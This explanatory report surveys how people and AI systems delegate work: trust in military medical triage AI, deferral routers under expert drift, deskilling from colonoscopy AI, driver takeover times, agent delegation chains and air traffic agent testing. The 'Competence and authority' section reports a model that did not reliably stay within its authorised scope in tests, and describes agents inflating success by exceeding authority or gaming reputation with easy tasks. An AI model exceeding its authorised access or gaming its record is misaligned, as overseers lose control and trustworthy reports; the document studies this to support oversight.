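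*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, an undated set of slides from the programme by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports results from 64 American military medical personnel. The researchers measured how much each medic's triage decisions depended on patients' responsibility for the situation, patients' links to the medic's unit, and the medic's safety. They also measured how each medic weighed treating known patients against searching for more. They then showed each medic decisions by AI systems that matched these priorities closely or poorly.

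Participants trusted an AI more when its decisions were closer to their own, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so similarity accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust. When participants had to choose between an AI matched to them and an unmatched one, those willing to delegate chose the matched AI 85% of the time. Because the choice was only between AIs, this result does not measure how many people would hand over a decision they could make themselves.

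In *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) describes related trials it ran in October 2025 at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton. The trials first used desktop exercises and virtual reality to measure medics' priorities, including moral responsibility, military affiliation, and patients' likely length and quality of life. The medics then reviewed decisions by an AI that represented a lead medic with priorities similar to or different from their own, and chose whether to delegate to it.

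Participants did not learn that the medic was an AI until after the exercise, so the trials tested delegation to someone with similar priorities more directly than delegation to a machine. People may treat the two differently. Participants in the drone experiment reported more trust when they thought their partner was human, although they did not always delegate more. Dstl's account of the trials, published in March 2026, did not include results.

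If medics are more willing to delegate, they could treat more casualties quickly, which is the benefit Dstl hopes for. They might also accept an AI that shares their priorities but is bad at recognising injuries, so competence needs a separate test. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment for wounded soldiers. An army should therefore not give medics an AI that favours their own unit, even if they share that preference and would delegate to it more readily.

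## When competence changes or outcomes go unseen

A competence model predicts future results from past ones, so it becomes less accurate when a team member or the cases change. Delegation makes such changes harder to notice, because a team learns how a member performs only on the cases that member is given. Delegation can also cause changes, since people may lose skills they stop using.

### Causes of drift

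People improve with practice over months and tire within hours. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. The paper also examines the records of 2,571 people who had each sorted 200 everyday photographs online. On this easy task, accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first hundred photographs and the second for only 18 people.

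An update can change a program's accuracy overnight. Accuracy can also fall while the code stays the same, for example if a clinic buys a new scanner or starts to see younger patients. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a sepsis model already used in hospitals that had a discrimination of only 0.63 in independent testing. Staff had not noticed the problem in routine use.

A simple way to track drift is to give old results less weight. Suppose each new case reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 2%, so the whole record never carries more weight than 50 new cases. If a member's accuracy suddenly drops from 95% to 85%, the estimate will still average 88.6% after 50 more cases and 86.3% after 100. A 10% reduction would respond faster, but it would limit the record to the weight of ten cases. Chance alone would then typically put the estimate off by about 8 percentage points, compared with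 3.6 points for the 2% reduction.

Neither version would track fatigue well in a radiologist who reads 50 images per shift, because the shift would end before the estimate was both current and reliable. The hour of the shift is a better predictor, since an analyst can combine results from the same hour on many days.

### Deferral when accuracy depends on time

The usual deferral rule gives a case to a person who is at least as likely to be right as the model. Mou and colleagues let the person's accuracy depend on t, the position of the case in a shift or session. The router then defers case x when

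P_t(person is right | x) ≥ max_y P(y | x)

The right-hand side is the probability of the model's most likely answer. It does not depend on t because Mou and colleagues assume the task itself stays the same.

Tracking drift in a team member's accuracy improves routing only if the drift changes which member is better. Suppose a model is right on 88% of a group of images, and a radiologist is right on 95% in the morning and 80% in the afternoon, or 87.5% overall. A router that uses only the averages gives every image to the model and scores 88%. A router that also uses the time of day gives her the morning images and the model the afternoon images, and scores 91.5%. But if her accuracy fell only from 99% to 90%, both routers would send her every image.

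The researchers built this router in two ways. The first has a separate "defer" output for each position in the session, so a session of 50 images needs 50 outputs. The second uses a recurrent network, which carries forward a summary of earlier steps. At each step, the network receives the image and whether the person's most recent known answer was right. In the tests, that information was available only for deferred cases, so the network reused the last known result whenever the model had handled a case itself.

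For the first experiment, Mou and colleagues chose three of the people who had sorted photographs. The first was nearly perfect for about 120 photographs and then got much worse. The second lapsed briefly and recovered, and the third declined more gradually in the second half. The researchers turned each person's 200 answers into an accuracy curve with 50 steps, then simulated an expert whose accuracy followed that curve. The table shows the percentage of photographs that the whole system classified correctly.

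| Router | Late decline | Brief lapse | Gradual decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores time | 90.4 | 91.5 | 93.9 |
| Separate output for each step | 93.8 | 93.5 | 94.9 |
| Recurrent network | 93.7 | 93.7 | 94.8 |
| Recurrent network without feedback | 93.3 | 93.6 | 94.8 |

Feedback on the expert's answers added at most 0.4 points, because the step number already provided most of the information the router needed. Feedback was more useful when the expert departed from the usual pattern, adding 0.2 to 0.6 points when the researchers lowered the expert's accuracy by 15 points for five steps.

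A real team would rarely know the pattern so well. The routers learned each person's pattern of lapses from the same session that supplied the test, but someone who loses concentration at photograph 100 today may not do so tomorrow. Mou and colleagues also tested the routers on the people's real answers, where the recurrent network gained 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points over the router that ignored time, though the smallest gain was not statistically significant. The researchers had calculated the curves from these same answers, so the test does not show whether a router could learn a person's pattern from earlier sessions.

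The second experiment simulated a radiologist reading chest X-rays over a working week. The radiologist's accuracy varied in a pattern taken from a study of 117,402 reports by radiologists in training, whose drafts tended to differ more from the final versions as the day went on. Mou and colleagues first stretched this pattern so that accuracy ranged from 69.5% to 88.5%, but the variation was still too small to change the deferral decisions, so they exaggerated it until accuracy ranged from about 50% to 100%. With this larger variation, the routers that tracked time raised the system's average discrimination from 0.79 to 0.84.

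Mou and colleagues present this as a stress test, not an estimate of how real radiologists perform. They had to exaggerate the drift, which may be the more useful finding for a hospital because it suggests that ordinary fatigue often won't change who should read an image. Fatigue could still matter where the radiologist and the model are almost equally accurate.

In a third experiment, on abusive tweets, the recurrent network gained 0.9 to 1.4 points when the experts' accuracy followed invented patterns of fatigue and practice. In all three experiments, the experts' accuracy depended only on time, but fatigue may reduce accuracy more on difficult cases. Mou and colleagues also note that a router that rarely defers to a person cannot detect when they have recovered, because it receives few new answers from them.

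### Selective feedback

Selective feedback, meaning outcomes only for the cases a member was given, can make a person appear to get worse when they have not. Suppose a person is right on 98% of easy cases and 80% of hard ones, while a machine is right on 99% and 75%. With equal numbers of easy and hard cases, the person is right on 89% overall and the machine on 87%. If the team gives the machine the easy cases and the person the hard ones, the team scores 89.5%, but the person's observed accuracy falls from 89% to 80%.

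The person's logged accuracy now falls to 80% although she has lost no skill, while the machine's rises to 99%. A router that compares these raw averages will wrongly send the person less work. If it gives the machine all the hard cases as well, the team's accuracy will drop to 87%. The machine's logged accuracy will also settle at 87%, but the router will not give the work back because 87% is still above the 80% last recorded for the person.

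Keeping separate records for easy and hard cases solves the problem in this example. The person's accuracy on hard cases is 80% before and after the change, and the router can compare it with the machine's 75%. However, the 98% estimate for easy cases will gradually go out of date, because she no longer handles any.

This correction fails when nobody records difficulty. A loss of nine points across an unchanged mix of cases would also reduce the logged average from 89% to 80%, so the outcomes alone cannot show whether competence fell or the cases got harder.

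An inaccurate record of difficulty can mislead too. Suppose the log labels 80% of cases correctly as easy or hard, and the machine starts taking all the truly easy cases, which it can recognise. Before this change, the person was right on 94.4% of the cases labelled easy (0.8 × 98 + 0.2 × 80). Afterwards, the cases labelled easy that reach her are all mislabelled hard ones, and she gets 80% of those right. Her record shows a drop of 14 points even after the analyst separates the cases by label.

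To avoid this, a team should log everything that influences who gets a case. A router can store its inputs and scores with each decision, but it is harder to record why a nurse glanced at a queue and gave the awkward cases to a senior colleague.

Another solution is to assign some cases at random with known odds. Suppose the router gives the person every hard case and a random 5% of easy ones. Out of 1,000 cases, she will get 500 hard cases and about 25 easy ones. If each easy case counts 20 times, her weighted accuracy will again average 89%. The log needs to include only the odds of each assignment, not the difficulty. But the estimate is uncertain, because one error among the 25 easy cases would change it by two points.

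### Learning while delegating

Online methods update the router after each case, but usually only the result of the chosen option is available. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies a router whose experts may change in availability and accuracy. For each case, the router either gives its own answer or chooses an available expert, then receives feedback on whether that choice was right. It usually takes the option that currently looks best, but in a small share of cases it picks at random from all the available options so that it continues to get evidence about each.

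Dang and colleagues measure success by regret, the router's total loss minus that of the best fixed rule of the same form, chosen with hindsight. They prove that under certain assumptions, expected regret after T cases grows no faster than T^(2/3), or √T under a further condition. A thousand times as many cases reduces the limit on average regret per case by a factor of 10 under the first bound and about 32 under the second. The limits also depend on the number of options, so they may be of little use to a hospital with a few hundred cases. A router with low regret can still perform badly if no fixed rule of that form can follow the drift.

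The random choices include the router's own possible answers. Suppose the options are "tumour", "no tumour" and two doctors, and the router explores on 4% of cases. It will answer "tumour" at random on 1% of cases and "no tumour" on another 1%, whatever the images show. A hospital could not accept that and would have to restrict exploration to qualified doctors. The published proof would not automatically cover the restricted version.

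Testing which of two qualified readers is more accurate can lead to extra errors. Suppose a machine is right on 85% of hard cases and a person was right on 80% before taking a course. If the course has raised her accuracy to 92%, the team should send her the hard cases. A trial of 100 cases would usually be enough to distinguish 80% from 92%. If she hasn't improved, she will make about five more errors in the trial than the machine would have. But if her accuracy is now 92%, the team could avoid about 350 errors by sending her the next 5,000 hard cases.

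That looks worthwhile on average, but the patients in the trial bear the risk while later patients receive most of the benefit. Exploration is easier to justify when the members' estimated accuracies are close, or when someone can catch and correct a mistake in time. If an error could kill a patient, the team should look for evidence elsewhere.

A router can also explore too little. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026), the router learns both when to consult an expert and how to correct its answers. Suppose the expert is a weather model that forecasts three degrees too high, with a squared error of 10 before correction and 1 after it. If the router's own forecast has a squared error of 4 and consulting the model adds a penalty of 1, the model is worth consulting only once the router has learned the correction. Poor early results could lead the router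 to stop consulting the model before then.

Montreuil and colleagues' method therefore gives uncertain experts a bonus and keeps consulting those whose corrected answers might still be good enough. Outcomes are easier to obtain in temperature forecasting than in medicine, because the next day's temperature can be measured whichever forecast the router used.

### Safer sources of evidence

Simulation lets a team test a member on dangerous cases without putting anyone at risk. It is especially useful for emergencies that are rare in ordinary work. But it measures competence in the simulator, where people may be more alert and nobody gets hurt if they fail.

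To assess a software update, a team can run the old and new versions on stored cases. Suppose they give different yes-or-no answers on 200 of 10,000 cases with known outcomes. If the new version is right on 120 of these and the old one on 80, the update improves accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. The team should also check which kinds of error have increased, since a small average gain could hide an increase in missed tumours. Stored cases cannot show how well the new version will handle images from a scanner that the clinic bought last week.

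A silent parallel run tests a new version on live cases, logging its answers without letting them affect anyone's care. The live British test of Google's mammography AI worked this way. A silent run does not show how staff would react to the output. Silent runs are also harder to do with people than with programs, because a person spends as much time on an unused answer as on a real one.

For people, double reading of a random sample is more practical. Suppose a machine handles 50,000 easy cases a year and a person also reads a random 2% of them. If she is right on 98%, the team can use these 1,000 readings to estimate her accuracy to within about one percentage point. The cases have to be chosen at random, because selective feedback returns if staff pick the ones that look odd. The team also needs the true outcomes, since two readers who agree can both be wrong.

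A random sample may contain too few cases of a rare disease to measure a reader's miss rate precisely. If six in 1,000 women have cancer, a random sample of 1,000 women's mammograms will contain about six cancers. A reader who found all six could still have a miss rate as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. The team could instead include more of the suspicious images, record each image's probability of selection, and adjust for those probabilities in the analysis.

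### When delegation changes people

In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation affects operators' skills. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to an operator, who must also take over when the system fails. But operators lose manual skills without practice, and a failure may demand more skill than normal running. Bainbridge observed that automated plants of the time relied on people who had learned by running the process manually, experience that later operators would lack. She suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift or, if that isn't possible, practise on a simulator.

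Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, tested whether something similar happens to doctors who use AI. They analysed colonoscopies by 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. In late 2021, the centres introduced a program that marks possible polyps on the screen, and from then on the program was on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the program was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

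The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. The rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower in the later period.

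Advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancerous, were almost unchanged at 0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after. Doctors found cancer in 0.8% of patients before and 1.2% after, but there were only 14 cancers in total. The study therefore does not show that the lower detection rate led doctors to miss more cancers or advanced adenomas.

Because the program was on or off by date, it did not leave only the hard cases to unaided doctors, so selective feedback is unlikely to explain the drop. But the later group of patients had more men and a slightly lower median age, and the earlier period fell mostly in autumn and the later one in winter. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so another change between the periods may have contributed. *Augmentation or erosion?* classifies the finding as a "signal", its term for evidence from single studies or designs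 open to confounding.

Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They averaged 27.6 years of experience, and three months seems a short time to forget how to find a polyp. They may have searched less carefully because they had become used to waiting for a marker on the screen. In a letter about the study, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled less when they used AI.

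Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in another letter about the study, suggest that doctors may shift their attention to other tasks, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They argue that this becomes unsafe if hospitals fail to maintain the skills doctors need when AI is absent or misleading. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their study as "hypothesis-generating" and call for better-designed trials.

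They also point out that if doctors get worse at working without AI, it could look better than it is in randomised trials. Suppose doctors who have never used AI find adenomas in 28% of patients, while doctors who use it on some days find them in 28% when it is on and only 22% when it is off. A trial comparing the two kinds of day will show a gain of six percentage points, although patients are no better off than before the hospital bought the program.

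A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
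|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). From a starting rate of 28.3%, that interval ranges from a fall to about 23% to a rise to about 31%, so the trial cannot rule out a drop almost as large as the Polish one. The experienced doctors also did no better while they had AI, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

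Budzyń and colleagues studied examinations done without AI while the doctors were still using it on other days, whereas Pedersen and colleagues studied examinations done after the doctors had stopped using it. A temporary lapse in attention could therefore appear in the Polish results and be gone by the last phase of the Norwegian trial. The less experienced doctors also gained many months of practice during the trial, which may have hidden some loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

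Other evidence is mildly reassuring. According to Pedersen and colleagues, a study by Okumura and colleagues found no decline in unaided detection after AI was introduced, and the doctors with the highest detection rates improved faster. The study lasted three years, so ordinary learning may again have played a part. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study of six doctors, found that those who had trained with AI later performed better on their own. Together, the studies leave it uncertain whether using AI reduces unaided skill and, if so, for how long.

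If a person's competence depends on practice, routing becomes harder, because the usual deferral rules assume that giving a case to one team member does not affect the competence of the others. A router that sends someone fewer cases could lower their accuracy, which would lead it to send them even fewer. Sending them occasional cases would help prevent this by providing both practice and evidence of their current skill.

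Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled practice with the AI off, in routine work or simulation, and separate audits of performance with and without AI. Practice on real patients means worse care for those whom AI would have helped. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If that gain applied to a particular doctor, 100 colonoscopies without AI would leave about eight more patients with undetected adenomas. For a doctor like the experienced Norwegians, the number might be close to zero.

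## Handing over a longer task and taking it back

A radiologist who receives a mammogram from a router can start from the beginning, but someone who takes over a flight, a sector of airspace or an emergency response halfway through has to deal with whatever the previous team member has done. Suppose a program dispatches a city's ambulances overnight without needing approval. If it starts making mistakes at 3 a.m., the duty officer who takes over inherits ambulances in the wrong places and callers who have already waited too long, while new calls keep coming in.

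The probability of success is therefore not enough to decide who should have such a task. The delegator also needs to know how much time will be left when something goes wrong, whether anyone will notice the error and be able to reverse it, and whether a successor will be ready. If f is the chance of a serious error during a shift, d the chance that someone detects it in time, and r the chance that the successor then puts it right, the chance of lasting harm is

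f × (1 − d × r)

In a hypothetical example, one dispatching program makes a serious error on 1% of shifts. The duty officer notices half of these errors in time and can correct 40% of those she notices. Another program makes a serious error on 3% of shifts, but she notices 95% of its errors in time and can correct 95% of those. The second program makes three times as many errors but causes lasting harm on about 0.3% of shifts, compared with 0.8% for the first. If nobody can undo an error, r is 0 and the rate of lasting harm depends only on f, the error rate.

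### Seconds before harm

Researchers have measured handovers most thoroughly in cars that drive themselves under certain conditions and issue a takeover request before they reach their limits. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first conscious input, such as turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees. The time budget is the interval between the request and the moment the car reaches its limit. The "takeover buffer" is the time budget minus the takeover time, so it is negative if the driver acts too late.

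Suppose a car travelling at 120 km/h will hit a broken-down lorry in ten seconds if nobody acts. The car takes two seconds to detect the lorry and one more to alert the driver, which leaves seven. Braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs about 70 metres to stop, a distance it covers in about two seconds at 120 km/h. The driver therefore has to start braking within about five seconds of the alert.

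Körber and colleagues tested drivers at this speed in 2016, also with a seven-second budget. The table uses their results for younger drivers, as listed by Liang and colleagues. The last two columns assume a log-normal distribution because takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses.

| Situation | Mean takeover time (standard deviation) | Slower than 5 seconds | Slower than 4 seconds |
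|---|---|---|---|
| No other task, light traffic | 2.58 s (0.97) | 2% | 8% |
| No other task, dense traffic | 3.52 s (1.17) | 11% | 29% |
| Phone conversation, dense traffic | 3.66 s (1.24) | 13% | 33% |

In dense traffic, the average driver without another task responds about 1.5 seconds before the deadline, but about 11% of these drivers miss it. If the car detects the lorry one second later, almost 30% miss it (last column). If the car detects it one second sooner, fewer than 4% do. These percentages are approximate because the assumed curve is least reliable for the slowest drivers, who matter most here.

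Published average takeover times can mislead a designer. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) collected 520 averages from 129 studies. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. Individual drivers can be much slower than their group's average, and Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that collisions are outliers in the distribution. Conditions that slow the average driver also tend to increase the variation between drivers, with a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and the standard deviation.

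Holding a device added 1.33 seconds to the average time drivers needed to take over. Drivers were also about a second faster the second time they took over in an experiment, so results from practised participants may underestimate how long someone needs in a first emergency.

Takeover time also depends on how urgently the driver must respond. Larger time budgets raised the average by 1.35 seconds. According to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), 26 drivers in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds when there was no emergency. The slowest might have responded much sooner in an emergency. *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), which reports the same experiment, found that responses were slower and more variable when drivers were busy with another task. Designers should therefore use times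 measured with urgency and distractions similar to those expected in operation.

In *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two real cars issued takeover requests only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before drifting out of their lanes. Even the fastest group average takeover time in the meta-analysis was longer. The paper describes 2.72 seconds as the minimum generally considered necessary for a safe takeover, but that figure is an average, and many drivers need longer.

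A driver can touch the controls without completing a takeover. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites a study in which some drivers pressed the brake but did nothing else to avoid a collision. It also cites researchers who recommend that in some situations the car stop by itself instead of asking the driver to take over. The simulated car in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* combines the two approaches by giving a sleeping driver 30 seconds to take over and then stopping. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and an ambulance service cannot stop answering calls, so they need another way to keep people safe until a successor is ready.

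### When the best person is the wrong fallback

A person who only monitors a system can lose track of what it is doing and why, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. That person may then take control quickly and still fail. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. According to the final report of the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau (2012), a pilot took the controls almost immediately, but the crew never recognised that the aircraft had stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected. The investigators also identified problems with training and the cockpit's warnings, so passive monitoring alone doesn't explain the accident. But the accident does show that taking over within a second or two can be of little use if the person taking over doesn't understand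 the situation.

In the ambulance example, suppose the duty officer is the city's best dispatcher and corrects 95% of errors when she has been handling calls herself. After five hours of watching the program, she has only a 60% chance of working out what is happening in time, so her chance of correcting an error is 0.60 × 0.95, or 57%. A less skilled colleague corrects 85% of errors, but he has been handling calls in the neighbouring district and has a 90% chance of understanding the situation in time. His chance of correcting an error is about 77%, so he is the better fallback.

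The officer's record does not show how hours of passive monitoring affect her performance, because she earned it while working actively. A competence model should include those hours among the conditions c. A dispatch service could estimate their effect by simulating failures without warning at different points in a shift and recording whether the officer identifies the problem and how fast she reacts. It could also have her handle some of the calls throughout the night to help her keep track of events.

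### Tracing a faulty handover

Designers can look for such problems before building a system. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) propose a five-step method for this in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*. The analyst first draws a diagram of what the person and the machine each observe, decide and do, then marks every point where information passes between them. At each point, the analyst works through general questions, such as whether the machine's output is accurate, whether it changes a lot after a small change in input, and whether the person will use it as the designer intended. The analyst then describes each possible failure in terms of the particular application and traces its causes and effects.

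Larwood and colleagues demonstrate the method on an invented air traffic control system. They based the system on an incident in December 2023, when a controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to give an earlier landing to an aircraft that had declared a fuel emergency. In the invented system, when an aircraft makes an unplanned request to land, a program and a controller each work out where to fit it into the landing sequence. The controller then chooses between the program's recommendation and her own plan. The handover fails because she can't understand the recommendation.

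The analysts say this failure may occur because the traffic is near the edge of the conditions the program was designed for, or because small changes in the data keep changing the recommended order. After several recommendations she can't understand, the controller may ignore the program even when it is right, or she may accept its plan without understanding it. A better display might help with both problems, but a general instruction to trust the program more would make uninformed acceptance worse.

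Adding times to the diagram would show how serious the instability is. Suppose the controller has to decide within 40 seconds, the program needs 10 seconds to produce a sequence, and she needs 25 to understand it. That leaves five seconds, so if the sequence changes while she is reading, she may not have time to understand the new one. The designer could make the program keep its first sequence unless a new one is better by a set margin. This would steady the display, but too large a margin could hide an urgent change.

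Larwood and colleagues also suggest warning the controller when the program approaches the limits of the conditions it was designed for, although they acknowledge that these limits can be hard to detect. They have not tested whether their method finds more failures than existing methods. The method also gives no probabilities, so a team would still need trials or a competence model to decide which failures to fix first.

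### Delegation along chains of agents

Handovers become harder to follow when one AI agent passes part of its task to another. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, February 2026) proposes a framework for these chains of delegation, which can also include people. The paper reports no experiments testing whether the framework improves results.

The framework matches tasks with agents through markets in which agents and people bid for work. The delegator compares their costs and estimated chances of success and checks digital certificates of their skills. Before assigning a task, it divides the work until someone can verify each part, for instance with an automatic test. This approach suits software better than emergency response, where a test could confirm that each ambulance went to the nearest caller even though the decisions together left a district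 without cover.

Tomašev and colleagues also note that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only easy tasks. They suggest replacing a single reputation score with separate credentials for different skills. Adjusting scores for task difficulty, as item response theory does, would address the problem more directly.

For long or critical tasks, the paper recommends monitoring the work as it proceeds, not just the final result. If an agent fails at something reversible, the delegator can reassign the work automatically. If the failure is irreversible and critical, the delegator must stop the task or call a person, according to the paper's framework. Calling a person helps only if there is enough time left for that person to take over. Frequent requests for approval can lead people to approve them without looking, so the paper recommends asking for closer attention when a task is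 critical or uncertain.

Permissions should narrow with each delegation. An agent that delegates part of its work would pass on only the access needed for that part, and in high-stakes work only for as long as the task lasts. The system would withdraw access automatically if the agent's reputation suddenly fell or its behaviour looked suspicious.

Accountability works through signed reports. If agent A delegates to B, and B delegates to C, B checks C's work and signs a report for A. B is responsible to A for the result and can seek compensation from C. The signature proves who checked the work but not how well they checked it. If C gets 10% of its tasks wrong, and B accepts all the correct results and detects 80% of the wrong ones, about 2.2% of the results B accepts will be wrong. If B detects only half the errors, that share rises to 5.3%. A therefore needs to know how good B is at checking,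 which may differ from how good B is at the task itself.

In a long delegation chain, the person who gave the original instruction may know nothing about the agents at the end. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the person for new authority. They also warn against including people merely to take the blame for outcomes they can't control.

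Limited permissions, automatic software tests and digital signatures are established techniques. The bidding markets, reputation system and liability firebreaks are untested proposals for high-stakes work, and so is the combination of all these parts.

### Competence and authority

A competent agent may do more than its delegator has authorised. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). A higher success rate would not have solved this problem, because an agent can complete a task by using access that nobody gave it.

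If a log records only whether tasks succeed, an agent can improve its record by exceeding its authority. Suppose an agent completes 990 of 1,000 tasks, five of them by exceeding its authority. Its success rate is 99%, but it would have been 98.5% if the agent had stopped at its limits on those five. The team should therefore log breaches separately from task success and estimate their probability separately too. By the 3/n rule, 300 independent tests without a breach would rule out only breach probabilities above about 1%, at 95% confidence.

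*Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* (2022) uses the term "authorised power" for the actions a team member may take without referring to a superior. In its proposed design, each part of the system predicts the consequences of an action before taking it. If the action would exceed a limit, the system refers it up the hierarchy, ultimately to a human team leader. An inquiry must be able to trace every action to an identifiable person or role in the organisation that uses or supplies the system.

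An ambulance dispatch program could be allowed to send any vehicle within its district but need approval for a dispatch that would leave the district without cover. Enforcing this limit with separate software would be safer than relying on the program to follow an instruction. The service would also need a rule for approval requests that nobody answers in time, because waiting could delay an ambulance as much as a bad decision would.

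### Licences, ratings and operating conditions

High-stakes operations already authorise people without estimating their chance of success in each case. In Britain and the European Union, an air traffic controller needs a licence, a rating for a type of control, and an endorsement for particular sectors or working positions. Controllers must renew the endorsement at least every three years, and must stop work if they doubt they are fit to continue. Like a competence model, these rules cover the person, the task, the conditions and the time.

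Engineers specify a machine's operational design domain, the conditions in which it should work. For a self-driving car, these might include certain roads, speeds and types of weather. The specification is useful only if the car can detect when it is about to leave those conditions, early enough for someone to take over.

An authorisation is less informative than a probability, because everyone who meets the standard qualifies, and it can't show which of two licensed controllers would do better today. But it gives an organisation a clear rule to check before work begins, even without data on similar cases. A router can then use a competence model to choose among the authorised members.

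### Testing air traffic agents as trainees

Project Bluebird has tried to assess AI agents by the standards used for people. The project is a partnership between NATS, Britain's main air traffic control provider, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) adapted the five-month basic course that NATS gives new trainees. The agents could practise on about 30 simulated exercises. Each agent then controlled traffic in three unseen 30-minute test exercises. Instructors wrote a report on each run, and a certified assessor used the reports to make the final decision.

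The researchers tested two agents in January 2025. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts and training materials, and Falcon searches for the best set of flight paths. The developers then revised Hawk, and the assessor judged it again in August. The table shows whether the assessor found each area satisfactory.

| Agent and test | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
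| Falcon, January | no | no | no | yes |
| Hawk, January | no | no | no | no |
| Hawk, August | no | yes | yes | yes |

A trainee has to be satisfactory in every area, so neither agent passed. Counting accidents or near misses would not have been enough to assess safety. Both agents kept aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, as the course requires. But instructors also teach trainees to give instructions that will keep the aircraft apart even if the controller says nothing more. The assessor found six cases in which Hawk had not ensured this, as well as one unsafe instruction.

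This standard also makes a handover safer. If the aircraft will stay apart without further instructions, a successor has time to understand the traffic before acting. The successor has much less time if the agent fails while the aircraft depend on its continued interventions to stay apart.

To test the grading, at least seven instructors independently assessed each of 19 runs, some performed by agents and others by human trainees. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, far above chance but low enough that a single instructor's grade would be an uncertain measure. Instructors agreed about as much on the agents' runs as on the trainees' runs.

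Even a pass would be limited evidence of safety. If an agent completed three independent exercises without a fault, its true fault rate could still be as high as 63% at 95% confidence. Human trainees face similarly few test exercises, but they train further before working alone. Instructors also have long experience of how people's skills carry over to new traffic, but little such experience with agents. Hawk's developers received detailed comments on its first test, so if the second test used the same exercises, some of the improvement in its results may not carry over to others.

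The assessment left out communication and human factors, two of the six areas in which NATS grades trainees. It also excluded radar handovers to other agencies and resolving conflicts through coordination with neighbouring sectors. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether an agent could hand a busy sector to a person. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes plans to assess another agent with the same framework and to add a category for how understandable its instructions and reasoning are.

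### European rules for overseers

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) non-binding *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) distinguishes between cooperation and collaboration in human-AI teams. In cooperation, the system helps a person reach their own goal under a fixed division of tasks. In collaboration, the person and the system share a goal and an understanding of the situation, and can change who does what as events unfold. Collaboration therefore depends more on communication and on the person's awareness of what the system is doing. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

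More broadly, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

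An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the act, including dispatching ambulances, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The act largely leaves aviation to separate rules, although lawmakers must take Article 14 into account when they write rules for AI safety components.

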